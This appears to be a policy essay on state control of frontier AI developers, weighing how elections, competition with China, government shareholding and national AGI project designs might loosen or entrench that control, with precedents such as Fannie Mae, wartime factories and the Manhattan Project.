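People can tell that a state-controlled developer is slow only if they can compare it with a faster one. For now, there are many such developers in the United States and China. Customers also notice quickly when control goes wrong. Everyone who used Anthropic's two best models lost access to them on the same day, whereas Indian taxpayers could ignore a loss-making state factory for decades.

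Taxpayers can read a state factory's accounts, but no accounts record the attacks that an AI review prevents. Delay may even be intended, as in Amodei's plan for a wait between generations of AI, so a slow developer isn't necessarily a badly controlled one. People could agree on every fact about a delay and still disagree about whether it was wasteful.

The comparison with other domestic developers could also disappear. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the government might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to take over the supply of chips. That could amount to a ban on large training runs anywhere else in the country, though she says its feasibility is contested. Only foreign models would then be left for comparison, and officials could dismiss them as insecure or copied.

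India's public accounts showed losses at its state firms for years, but its ministers sold very few of the firms. Inefficiency did little to end state control there, and it would probably do little to end state control of AI developers unless customers began to leave.

### A change of party has already ended control once

President Biden's executive order of 2023 required companies that trained very large models to share their safety tests with the government. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at such models. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but by June 2026 his own officials had stronger control than the order had provided, and were deciding when models could come out.

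Political change could end state control for good only if one party opposed it, and at present neither reliably does. Trump and Sanders both favor public stakes in companies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been privately pitching the idea to the administration before Sanders took it up. According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

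Voters are less divided by party over AI than over most issues. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports whether respondents thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight areas. The partisan gap was smallest on AI regulation, though the share of Democrats who thought she would have done better still exceeded the share of Republicans by 65 points.

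An election would most likely change the form of state control rather than end it. The review framework rests on an executive order, so a new president could drop it on the first day. American agencies created by executive order have been about twice as likely to close in a given year as those based on a statute. But Trump's return did not free Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from state control, although some of his officials wanted that, because by then the firms were useful to him. A president who can decide who gets the best models first would have a similar reason to hesitate before giving up control. Elections are therefore a moderate force against any single measure and a weak one against control in general.

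### China pulls in both directions

Competition with China would end state control if officials came to believe that control was making American developers lose. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington can delay or change access to American models through an opaque process, foreign customers have a reason to choose Chinese models that they can download and keep. In China too, a blunt takeover could drive away a laboratory's best researchers, so Beijing prefers to steer its developers instead.

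The same article lists a Chinese breakthrough among the events that could push Washington towards much tighter control. It also warns that each government sees the other's measures as militarization. Both could then keep tightening control without planning to, much as ratchet theorists suggested about American and Chinese expansion generally.

Whether foreign competition loosens or tightens state control of AI developers probably depends on what officials are trying to control. Competition gives them a reason to avoid slowing American developers down, but also a reason to keep those developers' models from foreigners. The June order fits this pattern because it was aimed at foreign nationals, though one order is weak evidence for a general rule. The nearest precedent is the uranium company USEC. Cheap Russian fuel first helped to close an American plant, and the government later paid to rebuild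 the industry. Foreign competition is likely to be one of the strongest forces acting on AI developers, but it won't necessarily free them from state control.

### Would a shareholder regulate less strictly?

*The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter Scenarica, argues that if the government owned shares in the companies it reviews, every delay it ordered would reduce the value of its own property. If a six-month safety hold cut a tenth off OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a fund with 5% of the shares would lose about $4.3 billion, and its manager would have a duty to point this out. Scenarica adds that this was less of a problem with banks and carmakers, because a regulator and a shareholder both want a bank to be sound, whereas a good AI regulator must sometimes hold back a product that would make money.

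The government already has a financial stake in companies it doesn't own, which weakens this argument. It takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If a delay costs a profitable company $1 billion before tax, the Treasury loses $210 million and shareholders lose the other $790 million.

| Government's stake | Lost tax | Lost profit on its shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $210m | $0 | $210m |
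| 5% | $210m | $40m | $250m |
| 50% | $210m | $395m | $605m |

A 5% stake would add less than a fifth to the interest the government already has in the company's profits through tax, while the Sanders proposal would nearly triple it. The comparison is less reassuring for developers that make losses, because they pay little or no tax. Visibility also matters, because newspapers would report a public fund's losses the next morning, while nobody announces the tax revenue lost to a delay.

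The government tightened fuel-economy rules while it owned most of General Motors, so ownership does not always make a regulator lenient. But the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac agreed to the net worth sweep, which gave the state almost everything the firms earned and kept them from building up capital that would have made them safer. The difference between the cases is consistent with the arithmetic, but two cases can't establish it.

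Shares could also make the government stricter, since an owner with half the votes could appoint more cautious managers. If the government held a stake in only one developer, it would gain when that company's rivals were late, so it would have a motive to review them more slowly. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove that motive but leave a bias against newcomers, which both Scenarica and Zuckerman fear.

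On balance, the claim is persuasive for a 50% stake but rather weak for a 5% one. Nobody can check it directly, because no AI developer has yet given the government shares.

### What eighteen days can prove

The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 ended after about two weeks. State control of an AI product can evidently end faster than in almost any past case involving conservatorships, war plants or post offices.

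The order ended within three weeks, for reasons that might not apply again. A single department had imposed it by letter and could lift it the same way. The department had hired no staff for the purpose, bought no assets and promised no dividends. One order is also too little evidence that such orders usually end quickly. Even if only one in five ended within three weeks, there would be a 20% chance that the first one would. By contrast, the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, from early in the year, was still in the courts in August.

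Officials also kept the power to issue such orders after this one ended. In June, The Cairo Review predicted that the dispute would strengthen the case for a more formal review, and officials completed their framework about a month after the models returned. The state's control of two products lasted only 18 days, but its control over product releases in general grew, which resembles the pattern Higgs described.

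### Speed, copies and power

AI differs from every earlier case in ways that could make all these judgements wrong, and one of them is speed. American agencies have been most likely to close about five years after their creation. A developer that produces a new generation every 120 days will produce fifteen in that time. An order that names a particular model soon stops mattering, but officials can keep applying a rule about "covered frontier models" to the newest ones.

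A government could return every decision to an AI company and still keep a copy of its model, whereas in 1946 the government could not sell a steelworks and also keep it. Grogan argues that a government with its own copy no longer depends on the supplier's policies or finances. The company would be free of state control, but for everyone else the state's exit would be incomplete because the state would still have the model. Copying can also defeat state control, since a government cannot recall a model once people all over the world have downloaded it.

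The most worrying difference is that control of AI might strengthen whoever holds it. Budget strain, elections and foreign competition end state control through people who can refuse, such as lenders, voters and customers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave a president $200 billion of bond purchases, but they did not help him watch his opponents or do without civil servants who might object. Very capable AI could help a president do both, and domestic surveillance was one of the uses Anthropic refused the Pentagon. This is speculation, because no government has yet entrenched itself this way, but if one did, the historical record would be a poor guide.

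The danger would remain even if the state left the companies alone. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, almost 70% expected AI developers to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. Three quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state.

### How would a single national project end?

Some proposals go well beyond vetoes and shares. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is wise or likely.

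She wants the project's leaders to plan from the start for its end and to keep the option to abandon the race if the systems prove impossible to control. Work would halt when a model crossed a set risk threshold, and either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency stop. The project would have to show at formal checkpoints that continuing was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject the training of each new model.

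These are good terms for stopping a project, but none of her seven safety features is a procedure for returning researchers, computers or models to private companies. She uses "end-state" to mean what the country does once it has AGI, including how to avoid a war over it.

Belfield's proposal is for a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. He thinks it would be more legitimate and secure than a race between companies or countries. It would proceed in five phases:

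1. The partners agree on a pilot project.
2. They run the pilot.
3. They increase investment gradually, depending on how the pilot goes.
4. They fold the remaining projects into the joint one.
5. They make agreements with adversaries.

The third phase allows the partners to stop early, an option the Manhattan Project lacked. But there is no sixth phase in which the project closes or lets its members leave. The fourth phase would also remove the independent developers against which anyone could judge the project's performance. Belfield expects the institutions he describes to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" for closing loopholes. He considers this an advantage, and it may be one, but it also resembles Pierson's description of a path that gets harder to leave.

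The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for ending state control, since the American government still owns its laboratories eighty years later. A better plan could borrow from the wartime factories and price controls. Factory operators often had an option to buy from the start, and price control expired unless Congress voted to extend it. But Congress wrote its rules for selling the plants too late to change who ended up with them. An AI project would have to settle purchase options, an expiry date and rules for sale before it absorbed its first company. It would also have to decide who may keep a copy of the models, which wartime planners didn't have to consider.
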